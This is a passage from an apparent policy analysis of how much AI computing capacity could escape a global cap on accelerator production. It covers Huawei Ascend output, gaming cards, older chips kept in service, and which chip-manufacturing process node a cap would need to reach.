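The 950PR figure comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. For the 910C, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, subtracts the memory in chips Huawei had already made, and allows for losing a fifth of the memory in packaging. That leaves enough for 280,000 chips. HBM smuggled in 2025 went into that year's chips, which left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000.

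The smuggling figures are the weakest part. Epoch AI estimates them by dividing unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. For Chinese HBM, it models output from CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, and the much smaller XMC.

Over the same year, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips with a combined capacity of 23 million H100e. Huawei would make a quarter as many chips but provide less than 4% as much computing capacity, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of the estimate. Counting only Huawei's 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM, the figure would be about 0.5%.

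Huawei compares slightly better on memory bandwidth. The 1.5 million chips have as much bandwidth as about 1.15 million H100s, or between 5% and 6% of Nvidia's total, so they would add somewhat more to decoding than to training.

Evidence from late 2026 supports part of the model. *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial portal 中财网, cites broker research that also gives a 2026 target of about 750,000 for the 950PR. But according to the same research, the 950DT will be available in volume only at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, because of limited production capacity rather than weak demand. If all 320,000 of the 950DTs slipped into 2027, Huawei's 2026 output would fall to about 720,000 H100e.

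### Why an earlier forecast was much lower

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026. They thought the foreign HBM would run out by the end of 2025 and that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They wrote that Huawei could not make even a million chips without more foreign HBM.

Half of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate are 950PRs, which don't depend on standard HBM. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale inference. Ten days after they published, Huawei announced a chip that used slower memory only for prefill. Epoch AI's estimate also includes another 510,000 chips with foreign HBM, because it believes the stockpile lasted longer and smuggling continued.

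The two forecasts for Chinese HBM are close. Two million stacks of 16 gigabytes, the size used in the 910C, hold 32 million gigabytes. Epoch AI's 240,000 950DTs, with 96 gigabytes each, need 23 million. Most of the difference may come from Epoch AI's assumption that other Chinese chip designers take a quarter of CXMT's output.

The lower forecast underestimated how readily Huawei would design a chip around the HBM shortage, but as far as anyone can tell, it was not wrong about Chinese HBM. A regulator who plans to enforce a cap by restricting HBM would also risk chipmakers designing around the restriction, although a prefill chip cannot replace a chip with HBM for most decoding.

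### Estimates for 2028 and 2030

The stockpile will not last beyond 2026, so Epoch AI bases its later estimates mainly on Chinese HBM.

| Scenario | Huawei's output | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | 0.12 million H100e | 0.5% |
| 2026, all sources of memory | 0.88 million | Less than 4% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | About 1 million | About 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM | About 11 million | About 11% |
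| 2030, rapid growth in Chinese HBM | 12 to 18 million | 12% to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

Epoch AI assumes that CXMT increases its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, and that Huawei gets 65% of that HBM. It also assumes that a memory wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Nvidia's output would reach nearly 100 million H100e in 2028. Huawei would have about 1% of Nvidia's output but about 9% of its usable HBM, because each gigabyte in Nvidia's newest chips supports about nine times as much arithmetic as a gigabyte in Huawei's.

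The smuggling scenario is there to show a limit. It would take more than $40 billion worth of HBM, which Epoch AI considers implausible.

The 2030 figure is much rougher. It assumes that China starts 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of that year and devotes 30% of them to HBM, about 18 times the amount at the end of 2026. It also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, with 384 gigabytes of memory and a 4-bit speed of 16,000 TFLOP/s. Huawei has since announced 28,000 TFLOP/s for that chip, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (2026). If Huawei reaches that speed and the other assumptions stay the same, the estimate rises to 21 to 32 million H100e.

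Huawei has also moved up the schedule these estimates assume. It now promises the Ascend 960, with twice the 950's speed, for the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. But a faster design only helps if SMIC and the memory makers can produce it in quantity.

### Software and the training record

Developers program Nvidia's chips with its CUDA software. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is less mature. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) reports that the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, is a separate codebase that replaces large parts of the original. It supports only some of the features available on Nvidia's chips.

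Moving a model to Ascend chips can be easy in some places and laborious in others. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) is a model that analyses and generates images, and its developers trained and served it entirely on them. A compatibility layer redirected most calls meant for Nvidia hardware, but the developers had to rebuild the code that runs the model's experts. The memory on each chip was the main constraint in training.

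Developers adopted Ascend chips for inference first, and training on them has gone less well. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that its developers adapted the model's inference software to seven Chinese chip platforms, including Ascend. Patel and colleagues also report that using Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek's next model. This is consistent with the failed R2 run mentioned earlier, though neither account comes from DeepSeek. In June 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

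The Shenzhen government announced that a cluster of about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model, adjusting all of its parameters, according to *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). This was a partial success, since post-training refines a finished model and usually takes far less computation than pretraining.

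The best evidence on pretraining comes from China Telecom's technical paper *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), which describes pretraining a 285-billion-parameter model on 8,192 910Cs. To suit the chip, the developers chose 45 wide layers over 60 narrower ones, which made training about 10% faster, according to VietTimes' *Trung Quốc huấn luyện mô hình AI 285 tỷ tham số*. In tests on 1,024 processors, three software improvements each cut the time per training step by 7% to 15%.

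A well-staffed company can complete a large pretraining run on Ascend chips, but the run may be inefficient. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) reports 19.1% utilisation, or about 135 TFLOP/s per chip, for a 505-billion-parameter model on 384 910Cs. DeepSeek got at least twice that throughput from each H800 when it trained V3.

Slow links caused only part of the loss. The chips spent 31% of the time waiting for data from one another and 65% calculating. Even without the waiting, utilisation would have been only about 29%, so the software's inefficient use of each chip accounts for much of the loss. The measurement covers 21 training steps, which took less than three minutes, and the developers present it as a demonstration that the model trains stably. A long run would also lose time to failures.

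At 135 TFLOP/s per chip, China Telecom's cluster could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in about a month, but a run the size of Grok 4's would take 14 years. The Xing4 model uses 17 billion parameters per token. Assuming it trained on as much text as DeepSeek-V3, its training took about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, around 1/330 of Grok 4's total. None of these papers documents a model trained on Ascend chips with nearly as much computation as the largest American models.

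The software gap may narrow. The Ascend 950 supports CUDA's programming style, which should make it easier to port CUDA code to the chip. DIGITIMES reported in September 2026 that DeepSeek was bringing more of its development software to the chip. China Telecom says it is already training models with trillions of parameters on Ascend clusters.

### How a global cap would change Huawei's position

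These output estimates depend on export controls that deny Huawei foreign HBM. A global cap could weaken that limit by cutting production of leading accelerators, which would leave Korean and American memory makers with spare HBM. Huawei would be an obvious customer unless the agreement or existing controls prevented the sale.

Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with enough HBM for all the dies China could produce. That is about 4 million H100e, more than four times Epoch AI's estimate for the year. For at least the next few years, HBM supply would therefore matter more to the size of this leak than the number of DUV machines SMIC owns.

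Huawei's share would also be larger if the rest of the industry were capped. One million H100e a year is about 1% of the output Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028, but it would be 10% of the hypothetical cap of 10 million used earlier.

Buyers outside China could rent some of this capacity. In November 2026, Huawei and several partners opened the first cluster of 950DTs for foreign customers, which cost about $150 million, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). At the $20,000 per chip assumed earlier, that would buy at most 7,500 chips, or about 3,800 H100e, even if all the money went to chips and none to the building or network.

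## How much usable capacity the substitutes add together

The middle estimate for gaming cards already sold was 200,000 H100e, and Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to about 880,000. Their sum, 1.08 million, doesn't measure usable capacity for any real workload, because each chip's contribution depends on the task. A large pretraining run could use many of the Ascend chips but almost none of the gaming cards. A company running chatbots might get more from the gaming cards than their H100e figure suggests, because they have plenty of memory bandwidth, but it would get much less decoding from the 950PRs than theirs suggests, because their memory is slow.

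### Usable capacity for training and for inference

For frontier training, usable capacity is the number of H100s in one well-connected cluster that would advance a large pretraining run as fast as the substitutes would. For inference, it is the number of H100s that would generate as many tokens for users in the same time. The training figure starts from peak arithmetic speed and the inference figure from memory bandwidth, which usually limits how fast chips generate tokens. Bandwidth alone is a rough guide, because processing prompts takes arithmetic and large models need links between chips. Epoch AI published an index in November 2026 that combines all of these factors.

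Either way, four discounts reduce the peak figure:

usable capacity = peak capacity × relative utilisation × access × connection × memory

Each factor lies between 0 and 1 and compares the hardware with a leading accelerator in an ordinary data centre.

Relative utilisation is the share of peak speed that the substitute reaches, divided by the share that a leading chip reaches. The 384 Ascend 910Cs described earlier ran at 19.1% of peak speed. Their relative utilisation is 0.48 when compared with a leading chip at 40%.

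Access is the share of the hardware that its owners would let someone use for this work. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI notes that about half of Google's machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business. Other developers can rent only part of that half, because the cloud business also uses it to run Google's Gemini models for business customers. Google uses the other half for its own research and products, and a rival can't get it at any ordinary price.

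The connection discount is a multiplier that accounts for slow or unreliable links, including the splitting factor for training spread over several sites. For a gaming card in someone's home, it is practically zero for pretraining but may be close to 1 for running a small model that answers chatbot requests.

Memory capacity matters even when a model fits on the card. In the earlier example with many users, a B300 had 4.5 times the memory bandwidth of an RTX 5090 but did 8.3 times as much decoding, because the 5090 ran out of room for conversations. Dividing 4.5 by 8.3 gives the 5090 a memory factor of 0.54. The card has 0.53 times the bandwidth of an H100, so it counts as about 0.29 (0.53 × 0.54) of an H100 for inference.

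Even correctly discounted figures can count the same capacity twice, as when one company rents old chips that another was already using. A chip can't train models and serve users at the same time, so the training and inference totals can't be added together. Gaming cards and accelerators don't overlap in the figures used here because Epoch AI excludes gaming GPUs from its sales counts.

The two totals are still connected, because moving inference to uncapped hardware frees leading accelerators for pretraining.

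### One wafer as gaming cards or accelerators

A cap would also change what factories make. TSMC makes Nvidia's current gaming and data-centre processors on versions of the same five-nanometre process, so if a cap kept it from using a wafer for B300s, it could use that wafer for RTX 5090s instead.

The usual approximation for the number of dies on a round wafer is:

dies per wafer = π × (d ÷ 2)² ÷ A − π × d ÷ √(2 × A)

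Here d is the wafer's diameter, 300 millimetres, and A is the area of one die in square millimetres. The second term subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For the 5090's 750-square-millimetre die, the formula gives 70 dies per wafer. A B300 contains two dies, each close to the largest size that lithography machines can print, which Epoch AI puts at about 850 square millimetres. A wafer holds about 60 of those, enough for 30 B300s.

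| One wafer made into | Arithmetic speed at 16 bits | Memory bandwidth | Memory required | Rated power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 RTX 5090s | 14,700 TFLOP/s (15 H100e) | 125 TB/s (37 H100s) | 2,240 GB of GDDR7 | 40 kW |
| 30 B300s | 67,500 TFLOP/s (68 H100e) | 240 TB/s (72 H100s) | 8,640 GB of HBM | 36 kW |

(The calculation ignores defects, which would spoil similar shares of both dies because they are similar in size.)

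A wafer made into gaming cards provides 22% of the arithmetic speed and 52% of the memory bandwidth it would provide as AI chips, and the cards use slightly more power. Nvidia could raise the arithmetic share to 43% by removing the limit that halves gaming cards' speed in training.

Nvidia will make about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. At two dies per chip, halving its output would free about 5.9 million dies, or 98,000 wafers a year. Halving other designers' output would free more. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped the equivalent of 2.96 million H100s, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000 and Amazon 221,000, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Nvidia's share of the combined total was 68%. If the other three use wafers about as efficiently, halving all four companies' output would free roughly 145,000 wafers a year.

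Turning all of them into RTX 5090s would produce about 10 million cards a year, compared with perhaps 750,000 now in use. But those cards would replace only about 13% of the arithmetic speed and 35% of the memory bandwidth that the cap withheld. The shares are lower than in the wafer comparison because Nvidia's 2026 output includes Rubin chips, which are faster than the B300.

### What would limit the switch

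Factories can't immediately switch from Rubin to the 5090, because Rubin uses TSMC's newer three-nanometre process and the 5090's processor would have to be redesigned for it. A gaming version of Rubin would solve this, but *Nvidia's next-gen RTX 60 GPUs might not be released until 2028* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a leaker's claim that buyers may wait more than a year for one. Even with an existing design, analyst Ian Cutress puts the wait from starting a wafer to receiving chips at about six months, according to 24tv.ua's *Чому Nvidia не може просто збільшити виробництво відеокарт GeForce*. The chips then need memory and assembly.

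Memory is harder to redirect than the wafer comparison suggests. Gaming cards take GDDR7 and can't use finished HBM, so memory makers would have to change what they produce. They have the raw capacity to do this because HBM uses the same wafers as other memory. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* cites a Samsung executive's figures that put HBM at about 20% of the memory industry's output in 2026 and nearly 30% in 2027. If almost all HBM goes into AI accelerators, halving accelerator production would free about a tenth of the world's memory output at 2026 levels.

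Freed packaging capacity would help little, because gaming cards don't need the kind of packaging that H100s do. Packaging, rather than wafers, held back H100 production, as an Nvidia vice-president explained in Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA: GPU Supply Issues Involve Packaging, Not Chip Wafers*. Gaming cards need ordinary circuit boards and coolers, but the board makers shipped 44.8 million desktop cards in 2025 and could probably make a few million more. Servers and electricity for those cards should also be available, because the missing accelerators would have needed both.

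### The same diversion in reverse

The 2026 memory shortage shows how closely the two markets are connected, although so far capacity has moved toward AI. Engadget reports that the RTX 5090 apparently retails for $4,920, up from $1,999 at launch. It also cites a JP Morgan forecast that memory prices will rise 400% between 2024 and the end of 2026.

At $4,920, the RTX 5090 is a much weaker substitute than in the earlier tables. The B300's break-even price for training rises from $84,000 to about $115,000, still assuming 40% utilisation for both. For decoding with many users, it rises from $58,000 to about $82,000.

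Memory seems to have limited the supply of gaming cards too. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia RTX 50 Super GPUs are reportedly ready, but stuck in limbo*, describes a new series that Nvidia was holding back because its 3-gigabyte memory chips cost two to three times as much as the 2-gigabyte chips in current cards. Murtaza (2026), in *Micron reportedly ends production of 2GB GDDR7*, reports that Micron stopped making its 2-gigabyte chips in September, only months after increasing production. HWCooling's *Nvidia to cut GPU production by 20%* calls GDDR7 the main limit on gaming cards. Cutress finds that memory makers pay GDDR little attention but doesn't conclude that it is already scarce.

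If a cap made the larger memory chips cheap again, gaming cards would become better substitutes. A 5090 built with 3-gigabyte chips would have 48 gigabytes of memory instead of 32. In the earlier example, it could then serve 32 users instead of 16 and generate about 1,200 tokens per second instead of 910.

Reports that Nvidia is moving wafers from gaming to data-centre chips are less reliable. Leon's *PC Gamers Face Another Price Squeeze as NVIDIA Slashes Gaming GPU Supply* cites industry sources on the wafers and reports that Nvidia told its partners to expect 20% to 30% fewer gaming GPUs between November 2026 and January 2027. But TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Cuts RTX 50-Series Supply as RTX 60-Series Faces Possible Delay* traces that figure to a Chinese distribution forum.

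An earlier rumour of this kind does not fit the shipment data well. TechRadar's *Uh-oh — Nvidia could drastically reduce supply of its RTX 5000 gaming GPUs* relayed a claim that supply would fall 30% to 40% in the first half of 2026. Jon Peddie Research's figures imply that manufacturers shipped about 23.7 million desktop cards in that half, slightly more than in an average half of 2025. The count includes other brands and older models, so Nvidia may still have cut supply of its newest cards.

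It is also uncertain how quickly memory makers would return to gaming memory. A cap would free existing factories, while the SK Hynix chairman's estimate that adequate wafer supply will take "at least four to five years" to build is about new ones. Contracts might be a bigger obstacle in the first year or two. Engadget reports that Samsung has sold almost 80% of its 2027 memory output, with about 70% in five-year contracts.

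Nvidia would have a strong reason to renegotiate such contracts. In August it reported $279 billion of commitments for supply and production capacity, much of it for data-centre products, according to 24tv.ua. Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia's inventory build shifts upstream as memory costs bite*, calculates that materials and unfinished products made up 78% of its $31.6 billion inventory, up from 42% a year earlier. At a meeting about customers who couldn't pay for Nvidia's chips, Jensen Huang compared the wafers and memory the company had agreed to buy to an avalanche, according to Infobae's *Nvidia negociaba financiación multimillonaria para clientes que no podían pagar sus chips* (2026). With its accelerator sales cut in half, Nvidia would look for uncapped products it could make from these supplies.

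### Half of 2026 output for three years

The following scenario is an illustration. Its inputs are a mixture of estimates and guesses, and it is not a forecast.

Suppose that from the start of 2027 a cap holds the output of leading accelerators at half its 2026 level. It covers Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and any redesigned chip like the H20, but not China, gaming GPUs or desktop computers. Nvidia's 2026 output of 23 million H100e is 68% of the four companies' total, which is therefore about 34 million. The cap cuts that output by 17 million H100e a year. For inference, Nvidia's 2026 output has as much memory bandwidth as about 21 million H100s. If the other companies' chips have the same ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic, the cap removes bandwidth equal to that of 15.5 million H100s a year.

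| Leak | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Older accelerators kept longer | One extra year of service; 25% usable for training, 75% for inference | Two extra years; 75% usable for training, 100% for inference |
| Gaming cards already sold | Earlier low estimate, inference only | Earlier high estimate, inference only |
| New gaming cards from freed wafers | 5% of wafers, from the second year; half the cards go to AI, for inference only | 50% of wafers, from the middle of the first year; all cards go to AI and train at half the utilisation of leading chips |
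| Huawei's Ascend chips | Chinese HBM only; 50% usable for training, 75% for inference | Foreign HBM for 5 million 910Cs a year; 75% usable for training, 100% for inference |
| Desktop computers with unified memory | A million a year, busy 10% of the time, inference only | A million a year, always busy, inference only |

The figures for older accelerators start from the earlier sales table. One extra year of service preserves 1.3 million H100e at the end of 2027 and 13.1 million at the end of 2029. Two extra years preserve 1.6 million and 18.4 million. The low case for training assumes one extra year, so its three-year figure, for the end of 2029, is 13.1 million × 0.25 = 3.3 million. The inference figures start from the same numbers because most of these chips have bandwidth about in proportion to their H100e.

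The earlier low and high estimates for gaming cards already sold are equivalent in bandwidth to about 24,000 and 4 million H100s. Multiplying by the memory factor of 0.54 reduces these figures to about 13,000 and 2.2 million.

In the high case, 145,000 wafers a year × 50% × 70 cards per wafer × 2.5 years gives 12.7 million new gaming cards. At 0.29 of an H100 each, they provide as much inference capacity as 3.7 million H100s. For training, each card counts as 0.21 of an H100, and at half the usual utilisation they provide the equivalent of 1.3 million H100s. The training estimate is generous, because the run that reached half the usual utilisation trained a model with only 8.6 billion parameters. The cards would need about 160 million gigabytes of GDDR7 a year, far less than the roughly 1.3 billion gigabytes of HBM that the cap would free.

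The low case for Ascend uses Epoch AI's projections for Chinese HBM alone. Arithmetic output grows from 0.12 million H100e in 2026 to about 1 million in 2028, and bandwidth grows from the equivalent of 0.3 million H100s to 2.8 million. The calculation assumes steady growth between those years and no growth in 2029. The high case repeats the 5 million 910Cs (about 4 million H100e) that Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could make in a year with enough HBM.

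| Millions of H100s | Training, one year | Training, three years | Inference, one year | Inference, three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld by the cap | 17 | 51 | 15.5 | 46.5 |
| Older accelerators kept longer | 0.3 to 1.2 | 3.3 to 13.8 | 1.0 to 1.6 | 9.8 to 18.4 |
| Gaming cards already sold | 0 | 0 | 0.01 to 2.2 | 0.01 to 2.2 |
| New gaming cards | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 1.3 | 0 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 3.7 |
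| Ascend chips | 0.2 to 3.0 | 1.2 to 9.0 | 0.7 to 4.8 | 4.9 to 14.3 |
| Desktop computers | 0 | 0 | 0.02 to 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.45 |
| All leaks together | 0.5 to 4.5 | 4.5 to 24 | 1.7 to 9.4 | 15 to 39 |
| Share of what the cap withholds | 3% to 26% | 9% to 47% | 11% to 61% | 32% to 84% |

In the first year, the substitutes replace at most about a quarter of the training capacity withheld. After three years, they could replace nearly half of it and most of the inference capacity. Even in the high case, consumer hardware (gaming cards and desktop computers) replaces only 3% of the training capacity withheld over three years and 13% of the inference capacity. Most of the other replacement capacity comes from AI accelerators that already exist or that Huawei makes.

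The high totals are probably too high, because several of the high cases are unlikely to happen together. Gamers would be less willing to sell 18 million cards if AI companies were also buying every extra card Nvidia made, since replacements would be hard to find. Some of the Ascend total would exist even without the cap, because Huawei will make chips from Chinese HBM regardless. The cap adds only the chips made with any extra foreign memory it makes available.

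### Service life, Huawei and the growth of the industry

The extra service life of older accelerators affects the three-year totals most. The scenario assumes that owners would otherwise retire chips after four years. If they would have kept them for six years anyway, the cap doesn't extend the chips' use, so the calculation excludes them.

| Assumption changed | Training replaced after three years | Inference replaced after three years |
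|---|---|---|
| None | 9% to 47% | 32% to 84% |
| Owners would have kept chips six years anyway | 2% to 20% | 11% to 44% |
| Ascend chips fall inside the cap | 6% to 30% | 22% to 53% |
| No freed wafers go to gaming cards | 9% to 45% | 32% to 76% |
| Owners would have kept chips six years anyway, and Ascend chips fall inside the cap | 0% to 3% | Under 1% to 13% |

Bringing Ascend chips inside the cap reduces the high total for training from 24 million H100e to 15 million. It hardly changes what the cap withholds, since half of Huawei's 2026 output is only 0.44 million H100e. Its main effect is to stop Huawei from expanding production with the HBM that other companies can no longer use. Some of that memory capacity might go to gaming cards instead, but a wafer of gaming cards is much worse for training a large model than a wafer of accelerators with fast links.

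The percentages also depend on how much the industry would have made without a cap. The scenario assumes output would have stayed at its 2026 level, although it has been growing quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to make nearly 100 million H100e in 2028. If Nvidia's share stayed at 68%, the four companies would make about 148 million that year, and a cap of 17 million would withhold 131 million. That is more than five times the highest estimate of what all the leaks could add to training in three years.

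## Which manufacturing process a cap should reach down to

In the three-year scenario, a cap that included Ascend chips leaked much less training capacity. One way to include them is to define the cap by process node, so that it covers every processor made at, say, 7 nanometres or finer, whatever use it is marketed for.

The case for capping chips by process node has three premises. Few factories can run advanced processes, so inspectors could watch all of those factories. Chips from older processes do much less computing per wafer and per watt, so the hardware left uncapped would matter little. Factories are also easier to find and count than the millions of chips they make.

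The choice of node involves a tradeoff between the first two premises. If a cap reaches down to an older process, the chips left uncapped are weaker, but the cap also covers more factories, more countries and more products unrelated to AI.

### Four possible lines

Each line in the table also covers everything in the rows above it.

| Line | Main countries with factories inside it | AI chips just outside it | Ordinary products it adds |
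|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm | Taiwan, South Korea, United States, Ireland | Nvidia's A100, Google's TPU v4, probably Huawei's Ascend | Recent phones, laptops and gaming cards |
| 7 nm | Also China and Israel | Nvidia's V100 (12 nm), Groq's first processor (14 nm), Google's TPU v3 (16 nm) | Game consoles, PC and server processors from around 2020 |
| 14/16 nm | Few new countries, but more factories and companies, such as GlobalFoundries and UMC | Google's first TPU (28 nm) | Older PC processors, cheaper phones, network equipment |
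| 28 nm | Also Germany, France, Japan and Singapore | Mostly research chips, such as MIT's Eyeriss (65 nm) | Wi-Fi chips, televisions, cameras, car electronics |

The premise that governments can control chip factories is strongest at 5 nanometres. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a review of ways to enforce AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that governments could halt all production of frontier AI chips if they had to, because it depends on only a handful of chip factories, packaging plants and memory makers. They also think a factory for such chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today. But they expect this to change if dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, because simpler factories would then be enough.

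The premise is much weaker at 28 nanometres. This is roughly the finest process whose layers a deep-ultraviolet machine can print in a single exposure, so a manufacturer needs neither EUV machines nor the multipatterning that SMIC uses to reach 7 nanometres.

In MIRI's draft agreement, Scher and colleagues use the 28-nanometre definition for a narrower purpose than a production cap. Countries outside the agreement would need authorisation to buy non-AI chips of this class, while members could trade them freely among themselves. A separate clause would let the Executive Council limit annual production, but only of AI chips. Such a broad definition is tolerable for controlling trade with a few outsiders, but applying it to a production cap would put most of the world's car and television makers under the supervision of an AI agency.

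### Wafers and electricity for a million H100-equivalents

The next table shows what it would take to produce one million H100e, measured at 16 bits, with real chips from different processes. It uses the earlier formula for dies per wafer and ignores defects.

| Chip | Process | Chips needed | Wafers needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 5 nm family | 0.44 million | 15,000 | 0.8 GW |
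| Nvidia A100 | 7 nm | 3.2 million | 51,000 | 2.0 GW |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | SMIC, 7 nm class | 2.0 million | 29,000 | 3.2 GW |
| Nvidia V100 | 12 nm | 7.9 million | 126,000 | 3.8 GW |
| Groq's first processor | 14 nm | 5.3 million | 73,000 | 2.3 GW |
| Google TPU v3 | 16 nm | 8.0 million | 98,000 | 5.7 GW |

(Speeds and rated power are the makers' published figures, and the TPU v3's die area is approximate. Power includes servers and cooling, in the B300's proportion for every chip except Huawei's.)

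Older processes do worse. Doing the same arithmetic on V100s instead of B300s takes over eight times as many wafers and about 4.5 times as much electricity. Accounting for defects would narrow the wafer gap somewhat for the V100, since factories usually get better yields from mature processes, but would widen it for Huawei. If only 35% of the Ascend dies worked, as in the earlier yield example, Huawei would need 81,000 wafers instead of 29,000.

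However, the V100 dates from 2017, so comparing it with a new chip exaggerates the effect of the process. The H100 has 3.8 times as many transistors as the V100 on a die of almost the same size, but it does 7.9 times as much arithmetic, so about a factor of two comes from better design and faster clocks. A company designing a new 12-nanometre chip could get part of that gain. Groq's processor, which is made on a slightly older process than the V100, does about 70% more arithmetic per wafer, which suggests that this is possible.

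Wafer supply alone would not stop a manufacturer from doing this, because 126,000 wafers is a small order for TSMC, which can process around 17 million a year across all its nodes. But replacing the 17 million H100e a year that the cap withheld in the earlier scenario would take 2.1 million wafers of V100s, probably a large part of the industry's capacity at these nodes. Those chips would draw 64 gigawatts, compared with 14 for B300s.

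Demand for the chips also depends on the cost of electricity and hosting. Matching one B300 takes 18 V100s. At the rates used in the earlier cost tables, running those 18 for four years costs about $75,000, while buying and running a B300 for four years costs $71,900. At today's list prices, new V100s would therefore not be worth having even if they were free.

If a cap raised the B300's price to $100,000, a buyer could pay up to about $3,200 for a new V100-class chip before the B300 became the better purchase, assuming 40% utilisation for both. A better 12-nanometre design would be worth more. So a cap that reached down only to 7 nanometres might create a market for new AI chips made on slightly older processes, although nobody has much reason to make them now.

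Even a 28-nanometre process isn't obviously too old for inference. Google's first TPU, a 28-nanometre chip it began using in 2015, performs 92 trillion operations per second on 8-bit whole numbers. Matching a million H100s at 8 bits would take about 122,000 wafers of these TPUs, no more than would be needed with V100s at 16 bits, because circuits for multiplying small whole numbers take up little space. But the TPU wasn't built for training, and it reads its memory at about 1% of the H100's speed. Running language models on 28-nanometre chips would only be practical if someone designed a new one with much faster memory.

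### Counting factories and counting chips

The third premise is most convincing if the cap is zero. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), inspectors could use satellite images and electricity consumption to confirm that a factory has shut down. A factory that stays open to make phone processors looks much the same from outside whether or not it also makes accelerators, so inspectors would have to go in. The same paper suggests checking on site that a factory makes only authorised designs, or no more than a set number of chips. Scher and Thiergart would add cameras, employee interviews and stock audits.

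A cap on the total number of wafers processed at 7 nanometres or finer, for any purpose, would be simple to check, but it would make phones scarce long before the AI accelerators it was meant to limit. A wafer of B300s yields 30 chips, which together sell for about $1.2 million. A wafer of phone processors brings in less than $50,000, assuming each sells for $100. AI companies would therefore outbid phone makers for nearly every wafer.

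Bidders would have plenty of wafers to compete for. On the earlier estimates, the four largest suppliers of AI chips outside China use about 290,000 wafers a year to make those chips. SMIC alone was expected to have capacity for 720,000 wafers at 7 nanometres or finer in 2026. A process-node threshold therefore needs a second test to separate AI chips from other chips.

The US government combined two such tests in a rule for foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries to presume that any processor made at 14/16 nanometres or finer was a restricted data-centre chip. A foundry could overcome the presumption if a designer vetted by the US government, or one that met certain conditions, vouched for the chip's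 performance. It could also do so if the finished package contained fewer than 30 billion transistors and the foundry or an approved packaging company confirmed the count.

The agency's reasons for using the process node also apply to a cap. Shell companies had ordered chips for restricted customers, and a buyer could misstate a chip's speed. Contracts sometimes prevent a foundry from analysing a customer's design, and performance is hard to judge from a design file anyway, but the foundry always knows which process it is running. The agency uses the node as a first screen to decide who has to provide proof, and most phone and laptop chips made on the covered processes can still go to their buyers.

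### Memory stacked on 14-nanometre logic

A cap that stops at a given process node would lose much of its value if a new design let chips made on an older process compete with leading ones. Wei Shaojun, vice-president of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, argues that 14-nanometre processors bonded to 18-nanometre memory could approach Nvidia's 4-nanometre chips using only Chinese suppliers (TrendForce 2025, citing the South China Morning Post).

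In hybrid bonding, a factory polishes the faces of a processor and a memory die and joins them directly, so that tiny copper pads on one touch matching pads on the other. Data then travels a very short distance through many parallel connections, which raises memory bandwidth and saves the energy of moving data across a package. This would help decode most. Bonding adds no arithmetic circuits to the processor, so prefill and pretraining would still run at the speed of 14-nanometre logic.

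Wei gave a speed of 120 TFLOP/s and an efficiency of 2 TFLOP/s per watt. TweakTown's *China says its homegrown 14nm chips rival NVIDIA's 4nm chips*, citing DigiTimes, presents these as achieved results. 3DTested calls the design "strictly hypothetical", finds no evidence that it exists or that China could build it, and notes that Wei did not specify the numerical precision. No measurement of such a chip has settled the disagreement, so the figures are best treated as a target.

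The chip's relative efficiency depends heavily on the missing number format. If the 120 TFLOP/s is at 16 bits, the chip would be slightly more efficient than a B300, which reaches 1.9 TFLOP/s per watt, and almost five times as efficient as the V100. That would be remarkable for a process of the V100's generation, since most of the gain would have to come from using less energy to move data. If the figure is at 4 bits, the chip would be less than a fifth as efficient as the B300, which reaches 11 TFLOP/s per watt in that format.

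Even if the figures were right, producing enough chips would be a problem. According to Geopolitechs, Wei proposed using the technology for a supercomputer that performs 10^21 operations per second, or about a million H100e at 16 bits. It would need 8.3 million chips at 120 TFLOP/s each, and every chip would need a working bond between two dies.

Groq's processor is better evidence of what a designer can do at 14 nanometres, because companies have used it to serve models. It has no HBM and keeps the model's weights in about 230 megabytes of very fast memory on the processor. It therefore generates answers quickly, but the 32-billion-parameter example model, at 8 bits, would need at least 135 of these chips.

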